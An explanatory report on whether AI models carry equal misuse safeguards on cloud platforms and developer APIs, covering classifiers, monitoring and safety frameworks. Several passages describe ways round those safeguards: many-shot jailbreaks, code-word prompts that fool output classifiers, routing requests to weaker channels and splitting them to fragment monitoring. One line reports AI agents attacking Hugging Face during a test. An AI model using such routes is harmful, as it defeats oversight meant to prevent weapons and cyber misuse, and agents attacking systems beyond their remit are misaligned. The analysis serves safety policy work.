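# Do AI models carry the same safeguards on cloud platforms as on their developers' own APIs?

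## What protects a model, and who runs those protections on each channel?

Businesses usually reach large language models through an application programming interface (API). Their software sends text to a remote service, which returns the model's reply. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, which train some of the most capable ("frontier") models, each sell access through their own API. The big cloud companies sell many of the same models through Amazon Bedrock, Microsoft Foundry (which includes Azure OpenAI) and Google's Vertex AI, now named Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform in Google's documentation. Each route from a customer to a model is a channel, and the company that runs the model's computation on a channel is its operator. The operator may be the developer or the cloud company, and it may not be the company that bills the customer.

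Developers protect their models against misuse, and their published safety frameworks call for stronger protections once a model could help someone build a weapon or mount a serious cyberattack. Some protections are part of the model, so they are present on every channel where it is sold, while others are separate programs that someone has to run on each channel. Most of the doubt about whether safeguards are the same across channels concerns these separate programs.

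### The layers a request meets

The first protection is an account check. Before any text reaches a model, the service confirms who the customer is and whether they may use that model. For most models, a paid account and valid credentials are enough, but for a few the seller requires more information. Anthropic's documentation page *Claude in Amazon Bedrock (bedrock-mantle)* lists Claude Fable 5, a general-release model, as open to all Bedrock customers, and Claude Mythos 5, a model for cybersecurity and life-science work, as available only after verification. An account check can keep a person out, but it doesn't show what an admitted customer will ask.

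The request then goes to an input classifier, a separate system that reads the text and estimates whether it belongs to a forbidden category. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes the company's classifiers as prompted or specially fine-tuned Claude models, each monitoring for a specific kind of harm. Anthropic can block a suspicious request, or it can add instructions to the system prompt (the standing text that a model receives along with the user's) so that the model answers more cautiously.

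If the request passes, it reaches the model, which is trained to refuse certain requests. While the model writes, an output classifier checks the reply and can cut it off partway. Monitoring happens after the reply has been sent. Requests that look harmless individually may look harmful together, so Anthropic summarizes individual interactions and examines the summaries for signs of trouble across an account. Monitoring cannot recall a reply, but it can lead to a warning or a closed account.

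An outsider can partly tell these layers apart by the form of the response. According to Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, a classifier's intervention returns a response that counts as successful but has the stop reason "refusal", a failed input validation check returns an error code, and a refusal by the model itself arrives as ordinary text. A tester who receives a refusal as ordinary text therefore learns something about the model's training but nothing about its classifiers.

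Only trained refusal is part of the weights, the numbers set in training that make up the model. Ansari (2026) draws the same division in *Beyond Training*, a survey of controls on AI models in use, by asking which protections survive if an adversary retrains the model. Whoever controls the weights can train the refusals away, but a separate moderation classifier, rate limit or account suspension stays in force unless the adversary also controls the platform. When a developer hands a cloud company an unaltered model, the refusals come with the weights, but the cloud company must run the classifiers, account checks and monitoring itself or connect to somebody who does. Even the trained refusals may differ a little between channels if the system prompts differ, since Anthropic uses system prompts to correct some behaviour of deployed models.

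### Who runs each layer

Suppose a customer uses Anthropic's own API to ask Claude Fable 5 for working code to break into an unpatched server. Anthropic runs every safeguard on this channel. Its account system controls who gets access, its classifiers can block the answer before it starts or partway through, the model itself can decline, and Anthropic can later close the account.

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, handles authentication, access control and billing for Claude Platform on AWS, while Anthropic runs the model and processes the prompts and outputs, according to Anthropic's *Claude Platform on AWS*. Signing up creates a new Anthropic organisation, for which the customer gives a name, entity type, country and intended use and accepts Anthropic's Usage Policy. AWS's gateway could therefore reject the request for break-in code if the user lacks a valid credential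 or permission, which the customer's own administrator may have withheld. If the request passes the gateway, Anthropic's service handles it. AWS classes the product as a third-party offering, outside the scope of its own certifications and audit reports.

Claude in Microsoft Foundry follows the same pattern. According to Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry*, Anthropic operates the service regardless of which company's infrastructure hosts it, and reviews the content that its safety systems flag. Microsoft also names Anthropic as the operator of inference, the computation that produces a reply.

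On Amazon Bedrock, AWS runs the stack, and Anthropic's staff have no access to the inference infrastructure. Customers don't need an Anthropic organisation. AWS checks the customer's identity, then Bedrock's access criteria for the specific Claude model, and then the account's data retention setting. According to AWS's *Data retention*, Claude Fable 5 is available only to accounts that let AWS keep their prompts and outputs for possible human review, apart from approved exceptions. If the account is set to zero retention, the request fails before it reaches the model.

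Next, a classifier may refuse the request. Bedrock has a classifier on at least one of its two endpoints, bedrock-mantle. AWS's *Anthropic*, a page on the Claude models in Bedrock, explains how AWS bills requests that "a content classifier" refuses before inference or mid-stream. AWS's *This content has been blocked by our content filters on Amazon Bedrock* does not mention a developer classifier and traces refusals to the developer's safety training, the developer's acceptable-use policy and AWS's own abuse detection. The billing note does not name the company that runs the classifier, but it is presumably AWS, since Anthropic's staff cannot reach the infrastructure.

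If the request gets past both the classifier and the model's own training, AWS is responsible for monitoring it. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, AWS retains all Fable 5 traffic for up to 30 days, analyzes it automatically, and may have staff review whatever the classifiers flag. AWS may suspend a customer who breaks the terms or fails to answer its questions. This monitoring passed from Anthropic to AWS within months of Fable 5's launch in June 2026. At launch, customers had to agree to send their prompts and outputs to Anthropic for retention and human review, as InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) reported. AWS now calls that mode "legacy" and shares no content with developers.

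| Layer | Claude API | Claude Platform on AWS | Claude in Amazon Bedrock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account checks | Anthropic | AWS for credentials and permissions, Anthropic for sign-up and rate limits | AWS |
| Input and output classifiers | Anthropic | Anthropic | Documented on bedrock-mantle; presumably run by AWS |
| Trained refusal | In the weights | In the weights | In the weights |
| Later monitoring | Anthropic | Anthropic (inferred from its role as operator) | AWS |

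The company that operates a model can vary within a single cloud platform. Microsoft operates the OpenAI models on Azure, as InfoQ (2026) points out, but Anthropic operates the Claude models that Microsoft sells alongside them. Google Cloud offers two versions of Claude, which Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* labels "Anthropic managed" and "Google managed". When a request is refused, only the Anthropic-managed service can itself pass it to another Claude model, a procedure known as fallback.

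### Framework safeguards and general filters

People use "filter" for two different jobs. One is a framework safeguard, which is meant to prevent rare, catastrophic misuse. In *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, Anthropic says that Fable 5 has classifiers because of the risk of large-scale cyberattacks and bioweapons, and acknowledges that they are intentionally broad. They catch a large fraction of dual-use biology questions, including those on virology, toxicology and drug design, so Anthropic advises professional biologists not to use the model for research for now.

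General filters screen for hate, sexual content, violence or encouragement of self-harm. The right setting for these filters depends on the audience, and cloud companies let customers choose it. A publisher of crime fiction, for example, will want a different setting from a tutoring company for children. Ansari records four adjustable categories on Vertex AI (hate speech, harassment, sexually explicit material and dangerous content), each with five possible thresholds. Bedrock's counterpart, Guardrails, is a configurable layer that costs extra.

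A platform can have one kind of safeguard without the other. A strict hate-speech filter isn't designed to stop a polite technical question about making a virus more transmissible, and a biology classifier will let slurs through. The name of Google's "dangerous content" category suggests it might cover weapons, but doesn't show how well the filter catches an expert's questions. A configurable filter protects a customer from that customer's own users, but a customer who intends harm can turn it down or not buy it.

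A classifier refusal on a cloud channel proves that some developer or cloud classifier is running there, but identifying it as a framework safeguard requires checking the refusal category. Besides "cyber" and "bio", the categories Anthropic documents include "general_harms", help with building competing AI models, and attempts to extract Claude's internal reasoning.

### Three senses of parity

Parity, the equality of safeguards between channels, can mean that both channels have the same components, such as an output classifier. It can also mean that the components have the same settings, so that the classifiers are the same version, cover the same categories and trigger at the same threshold. Or it can mean the same measured behaviour, so that the same harmful requests get through equally often on both channels.

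Channels can share components but run them with different settings. According to Anthropic's support page, the company updated Fable 5's biology classifier on August 6, 2026 in its own apps and on its own platform, with Bedrock, Vertex AI, Foundry and Claude Platform on AWS "to follow". Anthropic also operates Claude Platform on AWS, so even channels with the same operator can have different settings. The channels waiting for the update were not necessarily less protected, because Anthropic does not specify whether the update tightened or loosened the classifier, and its stated aim is to block fewer legitimate requests.

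Equal settings make equal behaviour likely but don't guarantee it. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) measured open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and host, across independently run services. Hosts can differ in the safety wrappers they add, how much text they let the model take in, and how far they compress the weights. The study concludes that a model's name "is not a sufficient operational unit". This is evidence that hosts diverge, but it is weaker evidence about Claude or GPT models on the large clouds, where the developer has a contract with the host and a reputation to protect. Different components can also produce equal behaviour, for instance if a strict cloud filter catches what a missing developer classifier would have caught.

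Company documents can show that channels use the same components, and occasionally the same settings, but they can hardly show that a model behaves the same way on each. Anyone worried about harm cares about behaviour, and components and settings matter mainly as evidence of it. Behaviour is hard for outsiders to verify even on a single channel. *Silent Updates* (2026), a survey of nine developers, found that six publish safety comparisons for each model version, but none gives outsiders a way to link an API response to a safety evaluation.

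### Why averages mislead

Measured behaviour invites a further mistake, which an invented example brings out. Suppose that 90% of a model's traffic goes through a channel whose safeguards miss 2% of harmful requests, and the other 10% through a channel whose safeguards miss 20%. If harmful requests are spread like the rest of the traffic, the average miss rate is

0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 20% = 1.8% + 2.0% = 3.8%.

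The average miss rate is correct, but it understates the risk from people who intend harm, because they don't choose channels at random. Someone who knows about the weaker channel will use it and face safeguards that miss 20%, more than five times the average. If the developer halves the miss rate on the busy channel, the average falls to 2.9%, but that person's chance of getting past the safeguards stays the same.

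Repeated attempts make matters worse. If each attempt were independent, ten tries would succeed at least once with a probability of 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%, on the better channel, and of 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%, on the weaker. (Real attempts are not independent, since a classifier that has caught a request once will probably catch its near-copies.)

The argument assumes that the person can get access to the weaker channel, and a strict account check there could make up for a classifier that misses harmful requests. But ordinary customers can switch channels easily. Anthropic tells them that they can run workloads on more than one of its own API, Claude Platform on AWS and Bedrock, and switch between them when one fails. Switching also makes later monitoring harder. A person who divides suspicious requests between the Claude API and Bedrock leaves part of the record with Anthropic and part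 with AWS, which does not pass on the content it retains. An older version of AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* allowed AWS to share its classifiers' metrics with developers, without the underlying text, but the current version does not mention this sharing.

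## Do safety frameworks and laws require equal safeguards on every channel?

No major safety framework or AI law requires a developer to protect a model equally on every channel. Anthropic's policy came closest in 2025, when it required the company to document how its models met the same criteria on a partner's servers as on its own. Anthropic did not publish that document, and it dropped the requirement in February 2026. Most of the frameworks and laws now in force set requirements for a model and don't mention the companies that host it, so how they apply to cloud platforms is open to interpretation.

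### Anthropic's clause on partners' environments

Anthropic first published its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), a voluntary policy on catastrophic risk, in 2023. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) tied stronger safeguards to capability thresholds. A model had to meet the "ASL-3 Deployment Standard" (ASL stands for AI Safety Level) if it could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, or if Anthropic could not rule this out.

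The standard had seven criteria. Anthropic had to map the ways an attacker could misuse the model, build several layers of defence, and have testers attack the system to show that realistic attackers were highly unlikely to get dangerous help consistently from "any generally accessible systems". It had to fix weaknesses quickly, monitor how well the safeguards worked, and set terms for giving vetted users a less restricted model. Finally, it had to document how all relevant models would meet these criteria "even if they are deployed in a third-party partner's environment".

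The clause required partners' safeguards to meet a common standard but allowed their components and settings to differ. A common standard does not ensure equal safeguards, because one channel can pass comfortably while another barely does. Anthropic set no numerical pass mark for the attack tests, so the difference could be large.

On Amazon Bedrock, where AWS runs the model and Anthropic's staff have no access to the infrastructure, Anthropic can't meet the criteria alone. If a tester found a jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests that gets past the safeguards, Anthropic could retrain its classifier, but AWS would presumably have to install the new version. AWS also holds the logs that would show who had already used the jailbreak. To satisfy the clause, Anthropic would have had to explain in its document who did each of these jobs and how quickly.

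The policy required Anthropic to restrict deployment if it could not show that it met the standard. Anthropic could take interim measures, such as blocking some answers or substituting a weaker model, but had to withdraw the model if those failed. Anthropic repeated the partner clause in its ASL-3 Security Standard, which protects the weights from theft, presumably because a partner that runs a model holds a copy of its weights.

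Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) sets out the company's case that it met the deployment standard, which it first applied to Claude Opus 4. An appendix lists the evidence for each of the seven criteria. The entry for partners' environments reads "documented internally but not shared externally for confidentiality reasons". Anthropic also kept the details of its threat models internal, but it published a summary of them. The partner criterion is the only one for which the report contains no evidence. Anthropic says the documentation exists, but outsiders don't know which partners it covers, which safeguards each partner ran, or whether anyone tested them.

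A description of how Bedrock's safeguards fit together could help an attacker, and it might disclose terms that Amazon doesn't want Google or Microsoft to read. These are ordinary reasons to redact parts of a document, as Anthropic did in the rest of the report, but here it withheld everything.

### The promise to test for consistency

In the same report, Anthropic goes further than the clause by promising "ongoing testing for consistency in the performance of our safeguards across product surfaces". Product surfaces are, roughly, the places where people use a model, such as an app or an API, so this testing measures whether the safeguards behave the same way in each.

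Anthropic also promised to keep an inventory of its models on different surfaces and to assess whether it could still provide real-time classifiers, access controls, after-the-fact monitoring and rapid response. Its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of implementing the policy, is to consider these factors before the company puts an existing model on a new surface. If Anthropic learns of a change that could materially weaken the report's argument, the officer must investigate and take corrective action within 30 days.

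How far this commitment extends to clouds depends on whether Bedrock counts as a product surface, a term the report doesn't define. Anthropic lists "third-party environments" as a separate criterion, which suggests that product surfaces may be only its own apps and API. But a review of every new surface would miss some of the riskiest launches if it left out servers that Anthropic doesn't control. An earlier, non-binding plan from October 2024 doesn't settle the question. It gave Claude.ai and Anthropic's own API as examples of where the company's standard safeguards would apply, and listed "maintaining cross-platform consistency" among the subjects that needed further research.

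Anthropic could run such a test on a cloud platform without special access, by opening an AWS account and sending Bedrock the same prompts it sends to its own API. But the report doesn't commit Anthropic to publishing the results or specify how large a difference would count as an inconsistency.

### What versions 3.0 and 3.4 kept

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* replaced the whole earlier scheme in February 2026. The original policy required Anthropic to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* by the research organisation GovAI. Version 3.0 separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry, which Anthropic believes it cannot promise to do alone.

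The partner clause is absent from version 3.0 and from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on July 8. Anthropic gives no reason in the changelogs for removing the clause, but it dropped the rest of the ASL-3 criteria at the same time because it had come to regard fixed lists of controls for future models as "overly rigid". The Responsible Scaling Officer still reviews major contracts, including deployment partnerships, for consistency with the policy, but the policy no longer contains a specific requirement about partners' environments to check them against.

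Part of the clause may survive in the commitment on classifiers. For chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic plans to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections, including "classifier guards at least as robust as our initial Constitutional Classifiers". Anthropic introduced Constitutional Classifiers in 2025 to screen a model's inputs and outputs. The commitment sets a minimum for robustness but does not require classifiers to be equally robust on every channel. If the classifier on Anthropic's own API had improved greatly since 2025 while the one on Bedrock had stayed the same, both would satisfy the commitment, even though Bedrock would be much easier to attack.

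The commitment makes no exception for partners, so it most naturally means that no channel may fall below the 2025 level. That level is hard to determine because, as Anthropic warned in the safeguards report, its production classifiers were smaller than the ones outside testers had attacked and might be less robust. The commitment is also weaker than it looks. It appears in a column that Anthropic says only summarizes commitments from the rest of the policy and related documents, and adds no new plans. The rest of the policy lets Anthropic depart from the safeguards it has described if it tracks and reports noteworthy changes. Anthropic should also make "a strong attempt" to prevent lasting changes from significantly increasing the risk.

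Under the policy's industry-wide recommendations, a developer should make a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm by using "product surfaces" or stealing weights. Anthropic expects to meet this standard for known types of chemical and biological weapons, but does not guarantee it. The policy again leaves "product surfaces" undefined, but a passage on malicious employees contrasts them with less restricted "internal tools". If product surfaces are the opposite of internal tools, they cover everything that customers use, including Bedrock, so the argument has to hold for an attacker who chooses Bedrock.

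Anthropic's policy sets no minimum strength for cyber classifiers on any channel, although the company gives large-scale cyberattacks as one reason for the classifiers on Claude Fable 5. Of the four thresholds in the version 3.4 table, two concern chemical and biological weapons, one concerns misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, and one concerns automated research and development. None concerns customers who use a model to break into computers. Version 2.2 listed cyber operations as a capability that needed investigation but attached no required safeguards to it. Anthropic could therefore run weaker cyber classifiers on a cloud platform than on its own API without missing any standard in the table.

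The policy now relies on Risk Reports instead of fixed criteria, and Anthropic is to publish one every three to six months. Each report must cover all publicly deployed models, describe the safeguards on each and discuss how well they work. Because the requirement applies to each model, a report can satisfy it without describing Bedrock separately. Anthropic may also redact information to comply with "contractual obligations with third parties", which could include obligations in a contract with a cloud company. Version 3.4 added a requirement that Anthropic disclose every redaction and aim to explain it briefly. Readers should therefore be able to tell that Anthropic has withheld something, but not necessarily that it concerns a cloud platform.

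Anthropic's published goals for stronger safeguards don't distinguish between channels either. One goal refers to classifiers for chemical and biological weapons without specifying where they run. According to *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, Anthropic completed this goal in October 2026 by building an internal method that could match the participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders to report jailbreaks, at finding them.

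### The frameworks of OpenAI, Google, Amazon and Microsoft

OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework requires safeguards before the company deploys a model with "High" capability in a dangerous field such as biology or cybersecurity, and stricter ones at the "Critical" level. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published in September 2026, Astra is the first model OpenAI has placed at the Critical level for cybersecurity. With suitable tools and access, the model can find new vulnerabilities in many hardened systems and work out how to attack them, largely on its own.

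OpenAI's 2025 framework has no counterpart to Anthropic's old partner clause, but it calls for a new assessment if deployment conditions change so much that the earlier reports on capabilities or safeguards no longer apply. Its examples include allowing customers to fine-tune a model and releasing its weights. Selling a model on Azure would arguably be such a change if it lacked OpenAI's classifiers, but not if it had equivalent safeguards. OpenAI decides whether a change qualifies. The wording may also change, since Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that a new version was on the way.

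OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes the company's practice after that breach, in which its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test. OpenAI now monitors its frontier models in "most internal and external deployment settings", including all internal deployments that use tools. The document does not identify the settings that lack this monitoring. They could include cloud platforms run by other companies, but the wording is no evidence that they do. The passage is also mainly about models that misbehave on their own, rather than customers who seek help with weapons or hacking.

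OpenAI divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. Because external deployment is a single stage, a model that has passed the review for release on OpenAI's own API would not need another such review when a cloud company adds it, unless OpenAI decided to require one.

The 2025 edition of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has a similar structure. When a model reaches a capability level at which misuse could cause severe harm, Google must prepare and approve a safety case (a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable) before general release. The framework has no separate requirement for each channel and doesn't oblige Google to show that the Gemini API and Vertex AI are equally protected. This matters less than it does for Anthropic or OpenAI, because Google operates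 both channels and doesn't depend on another company to run safeguards on either.

Amazon's 2025 Frontier Model Safety Framework covers models that Amazon develops, such as its Nova family, rather than models it hosts for other companies. Microsoft's Frontier Governance Framework, from the same year, also appears to cover the company's own most advanced models. It relies on assessments that begin during development, which Microsoft controls only for models it builds.

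This leaves a gap for Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock. Anthropic's policy on catastrophic risk applies to the model, but Amazon, not Anthropic, runs it there, and Amazon's own framework doesn't apply to it. AWS has abuse detection and terms of use, but it hasn't published a commitment to keep a biology classifier at a particular strength. The contract between the two companies may include such a commitment, but it isn't public.

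### What the laws add

Safety frameworks began as voluntary documents, but GovAI describes them as a foundation for the EU AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. All three laws place their main duties for frontier models on the developer. None creates separate safeguard duties for a cloud company that only hosts an unmodified model.

Under the EU AI Act, the provider of a general-purpose model with systemic risk must assess and mitigate that risk. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model applies "regardless of the way the model is placed on the market", so a developer can't avoid the duty by selling through a cloud platform. Developers can sign the EU's voluntary code of practice to help show compliance. Its safety and security chapter calls for safeguards that withstand deliberate attack and suit how the developer releases and distributes the model. Signatories also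 send the EU's AI Office a report on each model, which is meant to describe the versions on the market and any differences in their safeguards.

That reporting duty is the closest thing in law to a comparison of channels. A developer whose model had weaker classifiers on Bedrock would seem to have to explain the difference to the AI Office. But the chapter doesn't settle whether identical weights with different classifiers count as different versions. The developer must also only describe differences, not remove them. The public may see only a summary of the report, while the AI Office can request information and evaluate models itself.

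SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and to comply with it. The law defines "deploy" as to "make a frontier model available to a third party", which covers a sale through Bedrock. But SB 53 leaves the choice of safeguards to the developer's framework, so a developer whose framework doesn't mention cloud platforms has no specific duty there. Developers must also publish a transparency report when they deploy a new or substantially modified model, but not when they add an unmodified model to another cloud.

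According to a footnote in version 3.4 of its RSP, Anthropic addresses laws such as SB 53 in "separate compliance frameworks". *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, relays a dispute in which the policy advocate Nathan Calvin complains that the separate framework is weaker than the RSP and has no binding provisions on Anthropic's internal use of its models. The separation also affects cloud platforms, though Calvin's complaint isn't about them. California can enforce the framework that Anthropic publishes under the law, while a promise that appears only in the RSP is voluntary. Such a promise still has some legal weight, because SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk.

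New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Amendments in 2026 brought it close to California's law, and it has the same limitation because developers write the frameworks they must follow.

### Does a promise about a model cover every channel?

One could argue that the current texts don't need a clause about partners, because a model is as capable on Bedrock as on Anthropic's own API, so a promise to keep people from using it to build weapons already covers both. RSP 2.2 required attack tests to cover "any generally accessible systems", which describes Bedrock whether or not the policy mentions partners.

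Anthropic's estimates support this argument. In the safeguards report, Anthropic assumed that an amateur weapon-builder would need dozens of answers over weeks or months, and would therefore need a universal jailbreak, one that works on most questions in a field. It expected highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks to be available on no more than one day in every five to ten. It considered it somewhat worse for its output classifiers to be down and harmful questions to get answers. That would be the case every day on a cloud channel with no classifiers and nothing to make up for them, which is five to ten times the maximum Anthropic expected for such jailbreaks. Someone with months to work could easily find that channel. So Anthropic can't exempt a widely available channel and still rely on its argument that the risk is low.

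This is a good argument about scope, at least for Anthropic's safeguards against chemical and biological weapons, but it establishes a minimum for every channel rather than equal safeguards across them. It is weaker for safeguards that no framework threshold requires, such as Anthropic's cyber classifiers.

A sceptic could still object that a promise gives little assurance if nobody outside can check it. A customer who knows that the promise covers Bedrock knows what would count as a breach, but not whether one has happened. The objection is strongest against the partner clause, because Anthropic kept the relevant evidence private even when the policy required the company to write it down. Version 3.4 of the policy no longer specifically requires that document.

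Some people could notice a breach. Anthropic must share unredacted Risk Reports with at least 200 employees, who can report violations anonymously. It also commissions a roughly annual outside review, but that review checks whether Anthropic followed its procedures and does not judge the results. A Risk Report must get a full external review if it is significantly redacted and covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated AI research, or if Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, one of its governing bodies, requests one. Weak safeguards on a cloud platform would not by themselves trigger a full review.

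In October 2026, Anthropic agreed to let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, independently assess its models and safety practices, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. The article doesn't mention cloud platforms. If METR's access extends to them, METR could ask for the evidence that Anthropic withheld in 2025.

The promise therefore still has some value, despite the sceptic's reply. Anthropic would risk legal and reputational harm by misdescribing its safeguards, and enough of its staff see the Risk Reports that a false one would be hard to conceal. But these checks work only if someone at the company compares the channels and the reports include the findings. Anthropic has already promised to compare safeguards across its product surfaces, and it could publish the results for each cloud without disclosing its contracts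 or the design of its classifiers.

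## Do Anthropic's classifiers run when Claude is sold through a cloud?

Company documents indicate that Anthropic's classifiers run on Amazon Bedrock, Microsoft Foundry and Google's Agent Platform, at least for the recent Claude models that also have them on Anthropic's own API. The evidence is most direct for Bedrock, because AWS describes both the classifiers and the response customers get when one blocks a request. Anthropic hasn't published results showing whether the classifiers catch as much on one cloud as on another. The differences the companies document mostly concern how a blocked request is handled, such as whether another model answers it and which company keeps a record of it.

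### How the classifiers check a conversation

Constitutional Classifiers are named after their "constitution", a set of written rules for what content to block or allow. According to *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic's researchers used these rules to generate artificial training examples. They varied the examples to make the classifiers harder to fool, and added a lot of harmless text to reduce mistaken blocks. If a new threat appears, Anthropic can change the rules, generate new examples and retrain the classifiers without retraining Claude.

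The original system pairs an input classifier with an output classifier. The output classifier checks the reply as the model writes it, which stops many attacks that rely on an unusual prompt. In many-shot jailbreaking, for example, the attacker fills the prompt with invented conversations in which an assistant answers harmful questions, hoping the model will continue the pattern. The attack succeeds only if the model writes a harmful answer, and the output classifier can recognise that answer even if the prompt is unusual. The input classifier can catch prompts that try to get around the output classifier.

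An output classifier that reads only the reply can miss harmful content that the prompt has disguised. For example, a prompt could tell the model to call each chemical by the name of a spice, so that the reply looks like a cooking recipe. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes exchange classifiers, which read the reply together with the prompt. To save computation, a small classifier screens every exchange, and a larger one examines only those the small one flags.

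The researchers also tried using a linear probe as the first stage. As a model writes, it produces large sets of internal numbers called activations, and a probe is a simple formula that turns them into a score for how likely the exchange is to be harmful. It adds little computation because the model produces the activations anyway. The researchers trained a probe on the activations of Claude Sonnet 4 and compared it with separate classifiers, one of them based on the small model Claude Haiku 4.5. For a fair comparison, they set every system to refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a collection of real exchanges with chatbots. The probe was nearly as robust as the separate classifiers, and combining a probe with a separate classifier improved robustness and reduced computation.

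A classifier's refusal rate depends on the threshold chosen for it, so two channels can run the same classifier with different settings. A lower threshold catches more attacks but blocks more legitimate requests.

To use any of these designs, a cloud company needs computing capacity for the classifiers, which are themselves language models, as well as for Claude. It must send the classifiers everything that Claude reads. Anthropic says that for Fable 5 this includes files, web search results and stored memories as well as the user's message. The cloud company must also be able to stop a reply partway through and to install new versions of the classifiers as Anthropic fixes weaknesses.

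A probe needs the model's activations, so whoever runs the model, which on Bedrock is AWS, would normally have to run the probe too. A separate classifier needs only text, so Anthropic could in principle run one on its own servers for a model that another company hosts, if the customer's text were allowed to be sent there. Anthropic doesn't specify in its instructions for customers whether Fable 5's classifiers include a probe.

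### What Anthropic's tests measured

Anthropic described its tests of the current safeguards when it released Claude Fable 5.1 in September 2026. ITPro's *Anthropic says Claude Fable 5.1 ‘sets a new standard for coding’* reports the company as saying that its cyber safeguards now produce 60% fewer false positives (blocks on legitimate requests). This is partly because Fable 5.1 is allowed to help users find software vulnerabilities, but not to write exploits for them. Some of the improvement therefore comes from permitting more requests rather than from better judging which ones are harmful.

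Anthropic also commissioned two outside organisations to test the safeguards, and the AI security company Gray Swan ran automated tests. Anthropic said that, as with Fable 5 and Opus 5, it had found no evidence of a "critical-severity" jailbreak, which doesn't rule out less serious ones. The claims that ITPro reported include no block rate or breakdown by channel, so they don't show whether the safeguards were equally strong on every cloud.

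When Fable 5 launched in June, an outside security researcher, Jamieson O'Reilly, tried to have it carry out authorised, multi-step break-ins. He told Information Age, in *Anthropic releases ‘Mythos-level’ chatbot to public*, that Fable 5 handed every turn to Claude Opus 4.8, an older and less capable model, and that the safeguard held up under sustained pressure.

O'Reilly probably tested a service that Anthropic operates, unless he had programmed the handover himself. Among the channels for software developers, Anthropic at the time offered automatic handover only on its own API and Claude Platform on AWS. His result is therefore good evidence that the cyber classifier worked on the service he tested, but weak evidence about Bedrock or Vertex AI.

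### Bedrock, where AWS runs the stack

Anthropic's staff can't reach Bedrock's servers, but the model there still has "blocking classifiers for dual-use content in cybersecurity and life sciences", according to AWS's *Claude Fable 5.1*. When a classifier blocks a request, Bedrock returns the stop reason "refusal" and the category of restricted content, as Anthropic's own API does. AWS warns that Fable 5.1 refuses materially more often than earlier Claude models, and advises customers to treat refusals as a primary response that their software must handle.

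The classifiers very probably run on both of Bedrock's endpoints, the addresses to which customers send their requests. AWS's billing note for Claude models mentions classifier refusals only on the endpoint named bedrock-mantle. But AWS's section on Fable 5.1's classifiers does not distinguish between the endpoints, and AWS offers customers of the other one, bedrock-runtime, a credit when Fable 5.1 refuses a request.

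AWS doesn't say which company made the classifiers, but it was most likely Anthropic. Anthropic listed Bedrock among the platforms that would receive its updated biology classifier after its own apps get it, which implies that Bedrock already had an earlier version. The two areas AWS names also match Anthropic's "bio" and "cyber" categories. So Anthropic probably supplies the classifiers and AWS runs them.

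It is less clear whether Bedrock runs all of Anthropic's classifiers. Anthropic also blocks attempts to extract Claude's reasoning and some requests for help building competing AI models. AWS's summary includes neither, though AWS may have left them out to keep it short. Neither classifier protects against weapons or cyberattacks, so their absence would matter more to Anthropic's business than to public safety.

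A customer can check for a classifier by looking at the category in a refusal. The stop reason alone may not be enough, because Anthropic's documents are inconsistent. According to its page on streaming, a refusal by the model itself arrives as ordinary text. But according to its *fable 5 fallback billing guide*, refusals by the model and blocks by a classifier both carry the stop reason "refusal", and the category identifies the classifier. A Bedrock response with the category "bio" or "cyber" is therefore good evidence that a classifier acted. An empty category is ambiguous, since Anthropic leaves the field empty for any refusal outside its named categories.

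The companies' documents also conflict about billing, which has a small bearing on security. Anthropic charges for some requests that its classifiers block before any reply begins, including those in biology, to disrupt large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards. It says this applies on every platform. But AWS tells Bedrock customers in its general billing note that a request is free if a classifier refuses it before the model starts work. In AWS's newer description of Fable 5.1, the charge depends on the category, as Anthropic says, so the general note is probably out of date.

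If the note is still correct, an attacker can test variations of a biology jailbreak more cheaply on Bedrock. The saving is small for short prompts. At Fable 5's launch price of $10 per million input tokens (a token is a word or part of one), 10,000 blocked attempts of 400 tokens each would cost $40. The same number of many-shot attempts, at 100,000 tokens each, would cost $10,000, which might deter some people.

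AWS adds one check of its own, scanning images in inputs and outputs for apparent child sexual abuse material. It may block the request, review the image and report it to the authorities. Customers can tell such a block from one by Anthropic's classifiers because Bedrock returns an error.

### Google's two versions of Claude

According to Google Cloud's *Safety classifiers for Claude in Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform*, Google screens the images that customers send to Claude for suspected child sexual abuse material, but doesn't screen Claude's replies. Google describes this classifier in more detail than Anthropic's classifiers, and says it is separate from the trust and safety filters "shipped directly with Anthropic's models".

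The phrase indicates that Anthropic supplies filters along with the model, and that Google's image check doesn't replace them. But Google doesn't list the subjects the filters cover or say who sets their thresholds. "Filters" could also loosely describe Claude's trained refusals, although those are part of the model and people wouldn't normally say they ship with it.

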